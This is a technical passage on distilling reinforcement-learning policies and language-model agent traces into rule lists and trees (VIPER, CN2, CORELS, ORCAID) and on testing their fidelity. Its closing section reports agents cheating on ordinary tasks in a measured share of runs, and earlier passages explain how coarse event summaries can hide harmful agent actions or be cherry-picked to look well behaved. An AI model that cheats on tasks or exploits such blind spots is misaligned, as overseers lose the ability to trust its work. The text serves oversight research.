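DAgger treats all disagreements with the original policy alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) illustrate the problem in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* with an invented corridor. The best policy walks left and, in one particular state, steps down to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left differs from it only in that state, but collects nothing. A policy that always goes right differs almost everywhere, but finds a reward nearly as large at the other end. Counting disagreements favours "always left", which describes the best policy more faithfully but is useless as a replacement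 for it.

VIPER, their method, adds the stakes to DAgger's loop. In each round it does the following:

1. It runs the latest tree (in the first round, the network) and records the states.
2. It labels each state with the network's action and adds it to the data.
3. It draws a new sample from all the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a).
4. It fits an ordinary decision tree to that sample.

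After the last round, it returns the tree that did best in validation. The weight in step 3 is the loss described earlier, meaning how much the worst action would reduce the return. Suppose this weight is 80 in the 50 logged states where the warehouse robot has to make an emergency stop, and 1 in the other 9,950. The emergency states then make up 4,000/13,950, or 29%, of the new sample instead of 0.5%, so a tree that ignored them would look very inaccurate.

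The weight depends on the worst action, regardless of which action the tree confuses with the right one. A state with two equally good actions and one disastrous one gets a high weight, even if the tree only mixes up the two good ones. Some networks give action probabilities but no Q values. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability, which measures how unlikely the network is to choose an action. That may not match how much reward the action would lose.

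Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with plain DAgger on Atari Pong, where a perfect score is 21. The network played from images, while the trees received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle. These are the smallest trees that reached each score:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The last point made the VIPER tree six times as large. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, so the equivalent rule list could have hundreds of lines. On CartPole, a tree with one test and two leaves, equivalent to one rule and a default, was enough for a perfect score. On HalfCheetah, the tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly lower than its network, 4,014 against 4,189.

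### What a solver could prove about the trees

VIPER was designed mainly to produce policies that a computer can check. Bastani and colleagues built a simplified Pong in which the paddle plays against a wall, and extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played it perfectly. They then used a solver to try to prove that a ball falling from the upper half of the screen would always be moving up again within 40 steps. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and misses it.

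They found two repairs, either lengthening the paddle or adding a test at the top of the tree that triggers a safer action in the dangerous region. The second is like adding a new first rule to a list. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. Such a proof has an advantage over testing, since the faulty tree had played perfectly in ordinary games.

The other proofs are narrower. For CartPole, the solver proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of its motion. A stronger property, that the system always settles back to balance, did not hold for the first tree or its network. The team had to extract another tree from a different controller to prove it, and that proof covers only starting positions very close to balance. For Atari Pong, they had no model of the game, so they could not prove that the tree wins.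 They could only compute how far the inputs would have to change before the tree chose a different action.

All these proofs apply to the tree. An engineer who puts the tree in control benefits from them, but they don't make the original network any safer.

### Improvements since VIPER

*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents that act together. Saulières reports that a variant with a mixture of trees outperformed VIPER in both fidelity and reward. But *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that both VIPER and this variant extract poor policies when trees approximate the network poorly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's but do not offer the best performance for their size.

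In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) shorten extracted trees by trial and error. They rerun the policy after each edit and keep the edit only if a statistical test indicates that the policy is not appreciably worse.

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses the network's Q values to decide where a surrogate needs more detail. The method divides the states into regions with one linear formula each, then creates new regions where the formula's actions have the lowest value. A low value can also mean that every action in that state has a low value, so the method may add some regions where a better formula would not help. VIPER avoids this problem by comparing the actions within each state.

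VIPER still falls well short of its networks on some tasks, but its score can depend heavily on which features its trees can use. In Garrido-Merchán's experiments with DoorKey, a grid game in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door, VIPER's trees scored 0.97 when they could use features such as "facing the key", and 0.51 when they had only the objects' coordinates. *DiPRL* (2026) reports that VIPER scored 0.55 in the same game, while its network scored 0.97. That low score may have more to do with the features than with VIPER.

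### Why rules cannot use raw pixels or free text

A rule compares a few features with fixed values, so each feature has to mean something by itself, which a pixel does not. A 40-by-40-pixel colour image contains 4,800 numbers, and moving an object slightly changes many of them. A rule such as "if pixel 812 is bright, turn left" would need a separate version for every place where the object could be.

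Garrido-Merchán gives a mathematical reason why many features are a problem. If a list divides each of *d* features into *B* intervals and the network's decision boundary is slanted, the disagreement between list and network shrinks only in proportion to 1/*B*, while the number of grid cells along the boundary grows as *B*^(*d*−1). With ten intervals per feature, there are tens of these cells for two features and tens of millions for eight. One rule can cover many cells if some features make no difference, so this growth is serious only when many features matter together, as pixels do.

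Free text has a similar problem. A rule that tests whether a customer's message contains the word "refund" would miss "please reverse the charge" and wrongly apply to "I don't want a refund".

### What features add and what they hide

Garrido-Merchán fitted trees to the same DoorKey networks using two vocabularies, to measure how much the right features can shorten a description. With features that describe objects relative to the agent, the median tree had 14 leaves under one algorithm and 17 under the other. With coordinates, it had 387 and 359. The trees with relative features also worked on grids of other sizes, while the coordinate trees scored zero there because "column 5 or higher" refers to a different place when the grid size changes.

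A simple rule can leave much of a policy's skill in the code that computes its features. Garrido-Merchán's rule list for DoorKey has a median of nine rules, and one of them amounts to "if there is a path to the goal, follow it". To evaluate that condition, the program searches the grid for the shortest path, which a reader can't see from the rule.

An object detector lets rules mention people and vehicles instead of pixels, but the detector's mistakes also affect the rules. "If a person is within three metres" means "if the detector reports a person within three metres". Suppose the detector misses 5% of people, while the robot's network, which works from the raw camera image, misses none of them. In about 15 of the 300 logged states with a person nearby, the list's output will differ from the network's, and an engineer may waste time looking for a fault in the rules.

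*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty in its experiments by taking the objects directly from the game software, so its results do not show what detector errors would do. The paper focuses mainly on which actions the rules may use. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues argue that rules for single joystick moves become too complex to read, so their rules choose among skills instead. In the submarine game Seaquest, a rule can send the submarine to the surface when oxygen is low, and a neural network then steers. The rules explain why the submarine surfaces but not how it avoids a shark on the way.

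### The lava gridworld

*Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (McCarthy, Nair and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a short summary can depend on hand-made features. The agent has to cross a five-by-five grid to reach a goal without stepping into lava. Its network takes an image of the whole grid as input, but the rules can mention only six squares in and around the agent's path, each labelled as lava, wall, goal or empty. McCarthy and colleagues took these labels directly from the game's code.

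They trained three networks, recorded 500 new episodes from each, and fitted rules in two stages. The first stage predicted whether the agent would go forward or turn, and was right 80% of the time. The second predicted the direction of the turn and was right 84% of the time. The rules varied widely in how often the agent followed them:

| Condition | Action | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| lava ahead | turn | 99% |
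| wall ahead | turn | 58% |
| goal on the right | turn right | 100% |
| wall on the left | turn right | 88% |
| lava ahead, left empty, front right empty | turn right | 69% |

The last rule probably lacks a feature. With lava ahead and free squares on both sides, the sensible direction depends on where the goal is. The network's input includes the goal's location anywhere in the grid, but the rules can use that location only when the goal is close.

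The wall rule is harder to interpret. The agent drove into the wall in 42% of the states with a wall ahead. The network may have been reacting to something outside the six squares. But McCarthy and colleagues mention that the agent sometimes got stuck in one place until time ran out, and a few such episodes could add the same state to the data many times. Counting each distinct state once per episode would help to tell these explanations apart. If repetition is the cause, the problem is how the rows were chosen, and adding features won't fix it.

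### Turning an agent's messages into events

Cho and colleagues reduce each message of a language-model agent to a single event by applying checks in a fixed order. If the message calls a tool, the event is the function's name. Otherwise, it is the message's action tag or, if there is no tag, the command in a block of code. If the message has none of these, the event combines the sender's role with the type of content, such as text from the user. Someone who knows the system has to write these checks for each dataset.

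The resulting vocabulary allows short rules, such as "if the last event was an edit, run the tests next", but it leaves out the content of each message. Deleting a temporary file and deleting the customer database both count as "delete file", and a text that promises a refund is the same event as one that refuses it. A harmful run can therefore look ordinary if each event follows the one before it in a familiar way.

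This loss hardly matters for some purposes. Cho and colleagues could predict failed tasks almost as well on most datasets when they kept only the sender's role, except where this left three symbols or fewer. But failed tasks often show visible patterns such as repeated attempts, while a single harmful act may differ from a harmless one only in its arguments. Event names may also reflect an agent's tools more than its language model. The automata that the team built for four models in the same customer-service tasks shared 80–92% of their transitions.

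An engineer can put back the details that matter for the purpose. "Delete file" might become "delete inside the working folder" and "delete outside it", and a payment might count as small or large. But each distinction multiplies the number of event types. Ten tools, four kinds of location and three outcomes make 120 combinations, so a log of 10,000 events would contain about 83 examples of each on average, and many of the rare ones might not appear. Another language model could label the content of messages, for example as a promise or a refusal, but then the rules would depend on a second opaque model and its mistakes.

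### Signs that the vocabulary is wrong

The clearest sign is that the agent takes different actions in states with identical descriptions. No rule list can separate such states, so the best it can do is to choose the most common action for each description. This gives an upper limit on fidelity that anyone can compute before fitting a single rule:

highest possible fidelity = (sum, over all descriptions, of the count of the most common action) / (number of recorded states)

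In the earlier example, the robot's network fails to yield to people who are standing still. If the features record only whether an obstacle is near, whether a person is near and whether the battery is low, the 300 states with a person nearby all have the same description, although the network yields in 280 of them and carries on in 20. The limit is then 9,980/10,000, or 99.8%, over all states, but only 93.3% over those with a person nearby. Because the overall figure can look harmless, the limit is worth computing separately for the situations that matter. Adding a feature for whether the person is moving raises both figures to 100%.

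This test needs two precautions. Some agents choose at random, as language models often do, so it helps to query the agent several times with exactly the same input. If its answers vary, at least part of the disagreement is due to chance, and no feature will remove that part. The test also fails when the descriptions are too detailed. If every state has its own exact distance and battery level, no two descriptions are identical and the limit is 100%, however useless the features are. Rounding the numbers to a few levels first avoids this.

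Other signs appear only after fitting. If fidelity stops rising even with a longer list and more data, the table probably lacks information the rules need. A long series of rules with slightly different thresholds on the same two features suggests a slanted boundary, which a single feature combining the two would capture better. If a list works in one warehouse but fails in another with the same kind of robot, it may be using shelf numbers where it should use distances.

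A vocabulary can also contain too much. If the robot's battery usually runs low around noon and the rules may mention the time, the list could end up with the rule "if it is noon, go to charge". That rule would match the log well even if the robot had no clock, and it would fail when the shifts changed. If the list is meant to describe how the agent decides, it is safer to leave out anything the agent cannot observe or work out.

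## Fitting a short rule list to the agent

Once the table of states and actions is ready, an algorithm has to find a short list that fits it. Checking every possible list soon becomes impractical. With 122 candidate conditions, there are about 1.8 million ordered lists of three conditions and 210 million of four. The main algorithms take different shortcuts, and the shortcut affects which parts of the agent's behaviour the finished list captures.

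### One rule at a time

Sequential covering builds a list from the top. It finds one good rule, removes the examples it covers, and repeats the search on the rest until too few examples remain. CN2, which Clark and Niblett published in 1989, works this way. To find each rule, it starts with candidates that have a single condition, keeps the most promising, tries adding a condition to each, and picks the best. The rule's action is the most common one among the examples it covers.

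Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, describe the usual score for a candidate rule:

score = (share of examples covered) × (accuracy of the rule − overall share of examples with the rule's action)

The first factor is higher for broad rules. The second is high when the rule is right much more often than always guessing the same action would be.

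Suppose we run CN2 on the warehouse robot's log, and no logged state meets more than one of the three conditions. The rule "if a person is within three metres, yield" covers 3% of the states and is always right, so it scores 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029. The rule "if no obstacle is near, no person is near and the battery is not low, carry on" scores 0.945 × 0.055 = 0.052. CN2 therefore picks the carry-on rule first and removes the 9,450 states it covers. Among the remaining 550, the yielding rule scores highest. Removing the states it covers leaves 200 charging states and 50 emergency stops, which one more rule can separate.

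The resulting list starts with the general pattern and may end with "emergency stop" as its default. It matches the log perfectly, as the original four lines do. But when a person is standing 40 centimetres away, the original list stops the robot, while the new one makes it yield. The log had no such state, so it gave CN2 no evidence for either order.

Removing covered examples helps the list capture rare behaviour here by raising its share of the remaining examples. Emergency stops make up 0.5% of the full log, but 9% of what remains after the first rule and 20% after the second. However, the stopping thresholds can prevent rare behaviour from getting its own rule. Coppens and colleagues required each rule to cover at least 20 examples, and a log of 2,000 states with the same proportions would contain only ten emergency stops. In an earlier version of the paper, Coppens and colleagues warned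 that these thresholds can be difficult to set and can have unexpected side effects.

CN2 also never revises a rule after choosing it. RIPPER, which William Cohen introduced in 1995 and others later applied to the system calls of computer programs, goes back over its finished rules and tries to improve them. It handles the outcomes from rarest to most common and uses the most common as the default, so on the robot's log it would start by looking for a rule for emergency stops.

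### Accepting any of several good actions

Ordinary CN2 has to reproduce one particular action in every state, even where the agent has no real preference. Coppens and colleagues changed this by giving each state a set of acceptable actions. An action *a* belongs to the set for state *s* if

π(s, a) ≥ 0.9 × (the highest probability that the agent gives any action in s)

where π(s, a) is the probability with which the agent takes *a* in *s*. If the agent goes up with probability 0.40, right with 0.37 and down with 0.23, the threshold is 0.36, so both "up" and "right" are acceptable. A rule counts as correct if it names either of them. One broad rule can then cover states that would otherwise need several.

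They first tried this on a 20-by-20 grid in which the agent has to reach the top right corner. Each step costs 1 point and stepping into one of a few muddy cells near the centre costs 10. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good. Standard CN2, which received one of the two at random, divided the grid into several sectors with different actions. The set-valued version needed only two rules:

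- if the agent is not yet in the last column, go right;
- if it is in the last column, go up.

This list summarizes most of the grid well, but it sends the agent straight through the mud. A second phase of the method fixed this by splitting the first rule into six. The resulting seven rules avoid the mud, but five extra rules were needed for a handful of cells.

The second phase, called refinement, runs the original agent again and records every state in which the rules would have acted differently. Each of these states goes into a new training set for the rule responsible, together with examples that the rule got right. CN2 then searches for more specific rules, starting from the old one. A reader can look at the short list first and then expand a rule to see its exceptions.

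The team also tested the method on a Mario game, with an agent that observes a 10-by-10 grid of squares around the character. The first phase used 50 recorded episodes to produce a list of ten lines, including the default. Seven lines have the action "jump" and three have "go right". Mario cannot finish the level by jumping so much, and the list performed badly. After refinement, its return over 50 episodes was similar to the agent's, but the rules were longer, one with seven conditions, which made the list harder to take in quickly.

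The ten lines also include a redundant one, which shows the weakness of choosing one rule at a time. The ninth line is to jump if a certain square is empty, but the default is to jump anyway, so deleting the ninth line would change nothing.

Accepting any of several actions makes a list shorter partly because the list no longer has to predict the agent's exact action. Under the two grid rules, the path always goes right before going up, while the agent may mix the two directions. The list works just as well as a replacement for the agent, but as a description it gives only an action that the agent rates as acceptable. Its fidelity should therefore not be compared with that of a list that had to predict the exact action.

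The method also assumes that similar probabilities mean similar quality. Coppens and colleagues chose a learning algorithm for which this holds, but many agents give nearly all the probability to one of two equally good actions. Coppens and colleagues suggest also applying the 90% threshold directly to Q values, the returns that an agent expects from each action. This fails when the values are negative, as they are in the grid. If the best action has a value of −10, the threshold is −9, and not even the best action reaches it. Setting the threshold a fixed margin below the best value would avoid this.

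### The best list at a given price per rule

CORELS, the algorithm by Angelino and colleagues that produced the reoffending list shown at the start, judges whole lists. It looks for the one with the lowest value of

R = (share of examples the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

Each rule except the default adds a penalty of λ. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects at least 1% of the examples.

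CORELS searches by branch and bound, building each list from the top one rule at a time. Later rules cannot correct the errors of earlier ones, so those errors plus the penalty for the rules so far set a lower limit on R for every list that begins this way. If that limit is no lower than the R of the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards all of those lists at once. When the same rules have come up before in a different order, it continues only with the better order. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) names three search orders for CORELS: breadth-first, depth-first and best-first. The choice affects the running time but not the final answer. Once nothing remains to be explored, the best list found is provably optimal for that table, those candidate conditions and that λ.

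The published version handles only two outcomes, but Angelino and colleagues describe the extension to more as straightforward. With the robot's four actions and λ = 0.01, these are the most important candidates:

| Rules before the default "carry on" | Share wrong | Price of rules | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.055 | 0 | 0.055 |
| Yield | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| Yield, charge | 0.005 | 0.020 | **0.025** |
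| Emergency stop, yield, charge | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The best list, with R = 0.025, keeps "yield" and "charge" and drops "emergency stop". No other list can beat it. A list with two rules and a default can predict only three of the four actions, so it must get at least 50 states wrong, the number in which the agent takes its rarest action. A list with three or more rules has an R of at least 0.030 even if it makes no mistakes. Once CORELS has found the best list, it can therefore reject every longer list without examining it.

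The winning list has a fidelity of 99.5%, yet someone who read it would conclude that the robot never makes an emergency stop. This omission results from penalizing the list's length. Angelino and colleagues prove that every rule in an optimal list must decide at least a share λ of the examples, because deleting a rule lowers the penalty by λ and adds at most one error for each example the rule decided. With λ at 1%, an optimal list therefore cannot include a rule that decides only 0.5% of the states, however serious those states are.

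The muddy cells disappeared from the two-rule grid list in much the same way. The rules Terra and colleagues extracted from trained networks had a related problem, because removing infrequent conditions left some states without a rule.

### Keeping the rare actions

Lowering the penalty per rule to λ = 0.004 gives the full list a lower total penalty (0.012) than the list without emergency stops (0.013). But adding any rule that corrects more than 40 states then also lowers the total, even if the rule fits only chance patterns in the log. Angelino and colleagues found that their lists stayed nearly the same across ten training samples at the penalties they had chosen, but varied more at lower penalties.

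Weighting the states by the cost of a mistake is more precise. Suppose each emergency state counts ten times. The total weight is then 9,950 + 500 = 10,450. A list with no rule for emergency stops gets 500 of that wrong:

- without "emergency stop": 500/10,450 + 0.020 = 0.068;
- with all three rules: 0 + 0.030 = 0.030.

The emergency rule stays in the list by a wide margin. However, too heavy a weight can push out other rules. If each emergency state counted 400 times, the total weight would be 29,950, and the 200 charging states would make up only 0.7% of it. The best list would then keep "emergency stop" but drop "charge". In this example, any whole-number weight from 3 to 200 keeps all three rules. An engineer can also avoid the side effect by dividing the sum of the weighted mistakes by the original 10,000 instead of the new total weight.

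CORELS has no built-in way to weight examples, though Angelino and colleagues mention it as a possible extension. Repeating examples in the training table has the same effect. They did this when predicting whether police would find a weapon on a person they had stopped and searched, which happened in only about 3% of cases. Repetition increased each training set from about 293,000 records to 567,000, roughly enough to make the two outcomes equally common. They left the test sets unchanged. An engineer fitting a list to an agent should also leave the test set unchanged, since fidelity on a weighted table is a poor guide to how often the list is right in ordinary use.

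The weights depend on what the rule list is for. If it will replace the policy, VIPER's estimate of how much return a wrong action could lose is a natural starting point. If it will describe the policy, the situations that the reader wants to know about should get extra weight, even if mistakes there would not reduce the robot's return.

### What the proof of optimality leaves out

CORELS can only use conditions that someone has prepared in advance. For the reoffending data, Angelino and colleagues turned six attributes, such as age and number of prior offences, into 13 yes-or-no features, then combined these into about 122 conditions with at most two parts each. For the robot, someone would have to include "a person is within three metres" as a condition. If the prepared conditions covered only two metres and five metres, CORELS would return a list with the wrong distance and prove it optimal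 among the lists those conditions allow.

In experiments, CORELS usually took seconds to find the best rule list and about ten minutes to prove that it was the best. The search can take too long when there are many features. *Fairwashing* (2019) explains that CORELS then stops when it reaches a limit on the number of partial lists, and may return a rule list that is not optimal.

Even when a rule list is truly optimal, other lists may score almost as well. *Fairwashing* also describes a method by Hara and Ishihata that finds the best list, excludes it, finds the next best, and so on. This is a useful check on a surrogate, because if the five best lists describe the agent differently, a slightly better score is not a good reason to trust the first one. But someone who wants a system to look well behaved can also use the method to pick the most flattering of several lists with similar scores.

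Newer methods remove some of these limits. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a formulation from 2021 minimizes the total number of conditions. CORELS, by contrast, applies the same penalty to a rule with one condition as to a rule with six, so only the prepared set of candidate rules keeps its rules short. A method from 2025 does not need a complete set of candidates at the start. It repeatedly solves a smaller problem to find a new rule that would improve the current model.

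Two methods related to CORELS produce probabilities instead of plain outcomes. Bayesian rule lists start from a prior, which can favour short lists with few conditions per rule, and search for lists that are plausible given the prior and the data. Angelino and colleagues note that this search reaches high accuracy fairly quickly but can't show how far the result is from the best possible list.

Falling rule lists also require the probability of the outcome to decrease from each rule to the next. A list that predicts collisions would have the most dangerous situations at the top, so a reader with little time could stop after two lines. The restriction makes the search harder, and CORELS's basic proof about how many examples a rule must cover no longer applies. Chen and Rudin's 2018 algorithm for fitting such lists allows different weights for the two outcomes, which makes it better suited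 to rare events.

### Slanted splits and formulas for continuous actions

All these methods choose from a small number of actions. Many robots instead have to set an amount, such as the torque of a motor. A list with fixed outcomes would need a separate line for every level of torque that it distinguishes. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, address this by letting each rule end in a formula. Their method, also called ORCAID, needs a network that it can query and a simulator. It works as follows:

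1. Run the network, group similar states into clusters, and draw new states at random from around the cluster centres. Ask the network for its action in each.
2. Grow a tree whose tests can combine several features, such as "0.5 × position + 0.8 × speed is at most 0.3".
3. In each leaf, fit a linear formula for every action and delete the terms that hardly matter.
4. Merge neighbouring leaves if a single formula fits both nearly as well, and simplify the conditions.
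5. Let the rules control the simulator, add states in which they differ strongly from the network, and repeat, as in DAgger.

The clustering in the first step also protects unusual states. It reduces thousands of nearly identical "carry on" states to a few clusters, and a small group of emergency states counts as much as each of these clusters, provided that the algorithm puts the group in its own cluster.

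Finding a good slanted test is the hard part because there are infinitely many. ORCAID draws many random boundaries through sampled states and compares them by how well separate formulas would fit on their two sides. If the best boundary is not good enough, ORCAID adjusts it further. The merging step matters because a tree often separates regions where the network behaves alike.

In MountainCar with continuous actions, the finished model has two formulas for the push on the car. The push is 0.8*x* + 0.4 in one part of the state space and 0.6*x* − 0.5*v* − 0.9 in the rest, where *x* is the car's position and *v* is its velocity, both rescaled. Three slanted tests decide which formula applies. The model has a size of 16, counting every coefficient and every use of a test, and it performs as well as the network.

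Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with three other methods on nine control tasks, from MountainCar to Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner with 17 features and six actions. The other three were ordinary decision trees; Cubist, whose rules combine single-feature conditions with linear formulas; and RuleFit, which adds rules as yes-or-no terms to one large formula. All four methods used the same sampling treatment and the DAgger loop. Each result is an average of nine runs.

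- **Return:** ORCAID generally did as well as the others or better. Trees and RuleFit sometimes earned less than 75% of the network's return. Cubist came close in most tasks and did slightly better in Half Cheetah, though the difference was not statistically significant. But its return varied widely when it had to balance a double pendulum, and it did worse than ORCAID in Hopper, a one-legged jumper.
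- **Size:** ORCAID's models were smaller than Cubist's in every task and much smaller than the trees in all but Half Cheetah, where the trees also performed much worse.
- **Fidelity:** ORCAID's actions were usually the closest to the network's, with Cubist second. A smaller average error did not always bring a higher return.

Size can make slanted rules look simpler than they are. A simple ORCAID model for Swimmer, a jointed body with two motors, divides all states into two regions with a single test. But that test uses a weighted sum of five features, and one of the motor formulas has seven terms and a constant, so few readers could apply the model in their heads.

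The team asked six language models to grade the surrogates on 15 questions, but did not test the surrogates on people. ORCAID scored better than ordinary trees in seven tasks and slightly worse in the other two. These scores are weak evidence about human readers, since the graders did not have to predict what the controller would do. On the largest task, Half Cheetah, ORCAID took about 30 minutes, compared with 15 seconds for an ordinary tree.

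Ringer and Tokic's pruning method, described earlier, records how much each simplification reduced the return. A merging step based only on prediction error cannot provide this information.

### Mirrored rules as a test of the network

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used their rules to find faults in the original networks. Many bodies are symmetric, so a controller that pushes correctly when a joint bends left should do the equivalent when the joint bends right, but a network can learn one side better than the other.

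The test takes a rule and reverses the sign of one or more features in its condition. In the Swimmer model, the condition depends mainly on the angle of the second joint, which has a weight of 0.7. Changing this weight to −0.7 gives the mirrored region. The mirrored rule uses the original rule's formula and overrides the network in that region, while the network controls the swimmer everywhere else. If the return rises significantly, the network was acting poorly in the mirrored region.

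The team tried four ways of selecting rules and features in each of nine runs. ORCAID's rules led to improvements in 92% of these attempts in Hopper and 61% in Swimmer, where the largest gain was 4.2%. They led to none in Reacher, a robot arm. Ordinary trees did almost as well in Hopper, at 89%, and better in Half Cheetah, at 19% against 14%. Mirroring therefore seems to matter more than the kind of rule.

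A surrogate does not need to be very accurate to be useful in this test. Models that divided the states into only two regions often exposed a weakness. An engineer could then keep the mirrored rule as a correction or retrain the network on examples from that region. The test depends on a real symmetry, though, and the warehouse robot should not treat a nearly empty battery as the mirror image of a full one.

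### Learning the rules by reinforcement

The methods so far imitate an existing policy. If the aim is to replace that policy, the rules can instead be learned from reward, without copying a network. This is difficult because a rule either contains a condition or does not, so it cannot be adjusted in small steps the way a neural network's weights can.

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, made the rules soft during training. A soft condition is partly true, and it can weigh several features at once. The list's output is a blend of the actions of all its rules, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can adjust it gradually. After training, they hardened the list by keeping only the most heavily weighted feature in each condition and the most likely action in each rule. These are the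 average returns:

| | CartPole | LunarLander | Wildfire tracking | StarCraft II task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| Hardened rule list | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Tree imitating the best policy | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

The soft lists matched or beat the networks, but people can't read them as if-then rules. Hardening makes the lists readable, but in LunarLander and StarCraft II it removed most of what they had learned. The hardened lists still did better than trees that imitated the best policy. In wildfire tracking, where drones follow a spreading fire, the hardened list also beat the network by a wide margin.

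*Iterative Bounding MDPs* avoids the hardening step by changing the task that the agent learns. "MDP" stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an environment with states, actions and rewards. In the changed task, the agent cannot base its choice on the real state. It knows only a lower and an upper bound for each feature, and at first these are as wide as possible. It can then do one of two things:

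- ask a question, such as whether the battery is above 20%, which narrows the bounds and costs a small penalty;
- take a real action, which moves the environment forward and resets the bounds.

Suppose the robot checks whether an obstacle is within half a metre, finds none, checks for people, finds one nearby, and yields. That sequence is one path through a decision tree. To write down the whole tree, a program starts with the widest bounds and follows both possible results of every check until it reaches a real action. The tree reproduces the agent's policy exactly because the agent's choice depended only on those results. A neural network can learn the policy and then be discarded. During training, a second network may receive the real state to help estimate future reward, but it does not directly affect the choice of action.

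The penalty for questions serves the same purpose as λ, but the agent compares it with the reward a question brings, whereas CORELS compares the penalty for a rule with the number of states the rule corrects. If the robot asks about obstacles in all 10,000 states at a penalty of 0.01 each, the penalties total 100. The answers let it avoid 50 collisions, so the question is worth asking if each collision would reduce the reward by more than 2 points. The emergency stop is therefore not dropped just because it is rarely needed, provided that the reward reflects how bad a collision is.

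The paper tests this approach, called CUSTARD, against VIPER on three small tasks. In PrereqWorld, where the agent has to make items in the right order, the best version of CUSTARD earned the same reward as VIPER with trees of average depth 3.9 instead of 6.0. In PotholeWorld, where the agent changes lanes to avoid potholes, it earned 49.2 out of a possible 50, compared with 46.3 for VIPER, with trees of similar depth, between nine and ten. Another version earned 45.4 with an average depth of about one, equivalent to one rule and a default, so the extra levels added rather little reward.

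When the tree's depth was strictly limited, learning within that limit worked better than imitating an expert. PotholeWorld has one slow lane without potholes. When the tree was too shallow to steer around the potholes, CUSTARD chose the slow lane, while VIPER still imitated an expert that changed lanes skilfully, and did so badly. The researchers designed the task to expose this problem, so the result shows that it can occur, but not how common it is.

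These tasks are all small. PrereqWorld had 128 states in the main comparison, and a state in PotholeWorld is a single number. Asking questions also makes learning harder, because the agent has to discover which information it needs as well as what to do with it.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Input needed | Guarantee | Typical size | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN2 and RIPPER | Recorded states and actions | None | 2 to 10 rules before refinement in the examples above | Poor early choices and redundant lines |
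| CORELS | Recorded states and actions, plus a menu of yes-or-no conditions | Best list for that table, menu and price, if the search finishes | 3 or 4 rules | Drops rare actions |
| ORCAID | A network to query and a simulator | None | From 2 formulas upward | Long formulas that are hard to read |
| Soft rules, then hardened | An environment with a reward | None | 1 to 32 rules tried | Loses return when hardened |
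| Iterative bounding MDPs | An environment with a reward | The tree is exactly the learned policy, but not necessarily the best one | Average depth of 1 to 10 | Hard to learn in large tasks |

When only traces of a language-model agent are available, the choice is between the first two rows. CORELS is better when there are a few dozen well-chosen conditions, such as "the last event was an edit", and CN2 or RIPPER is better when there are too many conditions to search completely. The methods in the last two rows produce a new policy instead of describing the existing one, so they are suitable only for replacing it.

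## Testing whether the rule list is faithful

Every fitting method produces a rule list and a fidelity score. A list can score highly and still omit important behavior, as the robot's list without emergency stops showed, so an assessor needs several tests to judge how far to trust the score. The easiest tests need only the log, and later ones need the agent itself, a simulator or a group of readers.

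### The score of the default rule

The default "carry on" alone matches the robot's action in 94.5% of the logged states, which is the baseline for any longer list. Adding the rules for yielding and charging raises fidelity to 99.5%. This reduces mismatches from 5.5% of states to 0.5%, a 91% drop.

That still hides the missing action. Per-action fidelity reveals it. For each action, take the states in which the agent chose it, and compute the share in which the list chooses it too. The average of these shares gives every action equal weight, however rare it is:

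| | Overall fidelity | Carry on | Yield | Charge | Emergency stop | Average over actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule alone | 94.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| List without emergency stops | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| List that stops too early | 98.5% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

The list in the last row stops for any obstacle within one metre instead of half a metre. Suppose the robot kept going in 150 states where an obstacle was between those distances. The list has the best average of the three, but it predicts 200 emergency stops and the robot makes only 50 of them. The assessor therefore also has to measure how often the agent takes an action when the list predicts it. For emergency stops, this list is right 25% of the time.

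Rare actions also provide few test cases. If the assessor sets aside a tenth of the log, that portion will contain about five emergency stops. A list that predicts all five correctly could still have a true fidelity of only 55% on emergency stops, because a list with that fidelity would get all five right about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Fifty correct predictions out of fifty would raise this lower limit to about 94%, if the stops came from separate incidents. Staging more emergencies in a simulator is usually easier than waiting for them.

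### An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs

Rare conduct is often the reason for studying an agent. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A description that left out cheating could therefore still match 99.2% of the runs for Astra and 81.4% for Hydrogen. Its score rises as the agent cheats less, even though it never identifies any cheating.

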